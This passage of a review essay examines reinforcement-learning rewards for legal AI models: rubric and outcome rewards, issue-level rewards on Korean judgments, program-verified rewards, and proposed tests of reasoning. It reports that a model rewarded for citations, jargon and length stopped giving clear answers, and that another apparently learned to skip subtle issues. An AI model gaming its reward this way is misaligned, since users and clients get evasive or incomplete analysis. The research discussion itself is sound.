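It is also unclear how much rare charges benefited. Kang and colleagues report identical scores on CAIL2018 whether they average over cases or over charges, which would be an unlikely coincidence. If the scores are all averages over cases, they mostly reflect performance on common charges.

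*LegalEvolver* (2026), a system trained with GRPO on 1,448 Chinese criminal cases, adds rubric-based rewards. Its average score fell by 1.6 points without the rubric rewards and by 3.0 without GRPO, so the rubric rewards accounted for about half of the gain from GRPO. Reinforcement learning doesn't always help. In *ReGal*, Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Indian judgments using feedback from another AI model, and the trained model did worse than supervised and commercial models.

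Rewarding a model for form is risky without also rewarding it for being right. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model only for citing sources, using legal jargon and writing at length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because it stopped giving a clear answer. It still gave one to roughly 35 questions, and 66% of those answers were right, compared with 56% of its clear answers before the training.

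### Rewarding each issue

Lee and colleagues also used the issue trees they built for Korean judgments as a source of reward. They trained Gemma 3 4B once with the full LEGIT score as its reward and once with a reward for the final order alone. The full reward raised the model's LEGIT score from 4.02 to 4.77 out of 10, close to the 4.82 of a model almost seven times its size. The final-order reward raised it only to 4.31.

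Half of the LEGIT score is for issues, which gives the model trained on them an advantage. But that model also predicted the final order better than the model trained only on the order. One likely reason is that a reward for the order alone gives zero both to an analysis that fails at the last step and to one that is wrong throughout, so the model has less to learn from.

The model trained with the full reward reached more correct conclusions but raised fewer of the issues. Lee and colleagues suspect that it learned to skip subtle issues because a mistake on one can lead to the wrong order. A client might reasonably prefer a lawyer who mentions a doubtful point to one who leaves it out. Each result comes from a single training run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

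### Rewarding verified law instead of rulings

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose a reward that does not depend on court rulings. The model would translate a legal rule into a program, and a small, separate program would test the translation. The model would receive full reward if its program is well formed and passes the tests, partial reward if it is well formed but fails them, and none otherwise. A program can apply some rules exactly, whatever a particular judge would do. Under German law, for example, a period of one month from January 31 ends on the last day of February, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day.

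Basing the reward on whether a program passes its tests would avoid rewarding judges' habits and mistaken verdicts. Heydari and Leowald call this reward "perfect", but it wouldn't be, because a program can pass its tests and still encode the wrong rule, as they acknowledge. The tests would come from legal commentaries and worked examples, so what counts as correct would still depend on somebody's interpretation of the law.

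The proposal also suits some laws much better than others. Wyoming's rule in the car accident experiment, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, would be easy to write as a program. For South Dakota's "most significant relationship" test, the checker could confirm that the model had considered every required factor in the right order, but not that it had weighed them well. Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested the design against other legal AI systems, so it is only a plausible way to train models on deadlines, taxes and eligibility rules. It is much less convincing for contested cases.

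### Does a better outcome score bring better reasoning?

The strongest evidence that rewarding case outcomes can improve a model's reasoning comes from Kang and colleagues. Three legal experts rated the four reasoning steps in 800 cases without knowing which model had written them. The experts found the reasoning about the charge satisfactory in 77% of cases after the full training and 59% after supervised training alone. For the reasoning about the sentence, the figures were 70% and 47%.

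Legally trained collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The fully trained model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% for the supervised model. The 83% figure depended heavily on the worked examples used in the supervised stage, which a larger model had written after being shown the court's result. When the larger model's instructions let it reason backwards from that result, the fully trained model changed its answer as expected only 60% of the time.

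These are good signs, but neither the expert evaluation nor the test with changed facts included a model trained on outcomes alone. The improvement could come from the outcome reward, the consistency reward or the changes to the algorithm. Kang and colleagues did include an outcome-only model when they had GPT-5.2 grade the reasoning in 500 cases on a scale of 1 to 5. The average grade was 3.14 after supervised training, 3.36 with the outcome reward alone and 3.90 with the full method. If GPT-5.2's grades are reliable, this suggests that the outcome reward alone helps a little.

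A proper test would start with several copies of the same supervised model. Some would train on outcomes alone, some on outcomes and reasoning, and some would get more supervised training on the same cases, to control for extra practice. Researchers would test them all on later rulings from courts with different rates of success. In some cases they would change a decisive fact, and in others an irrelevant one, such as the city. Without the irrelevant changes, a model that alters its answer after any edit would seem to understand the law. Lawyers would grade the arguments with the verdicts removed, so that a verdict that matched the court's couldn't influence their marks.

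If the outcome-only models predicted more rulings correctly but responded no better to decisive facts, they would have learned to predict rulings without learning to reason about cases. If their answers also changed depending on the city, they would have learned the habits of local courts.

Each kind of training would need several runs. In *Why2Speak* (2026), an experiment outside law, runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards. A reward meant to make answers depend on the model's stated reasoning also failed to do so. The computing is affordable for small models. The two training runs by Lee and colleagues together took about 60 hours on eight graphics processors, so five runs of each would take less than two weeks. The lawyers' time would probably cost more than the computing.
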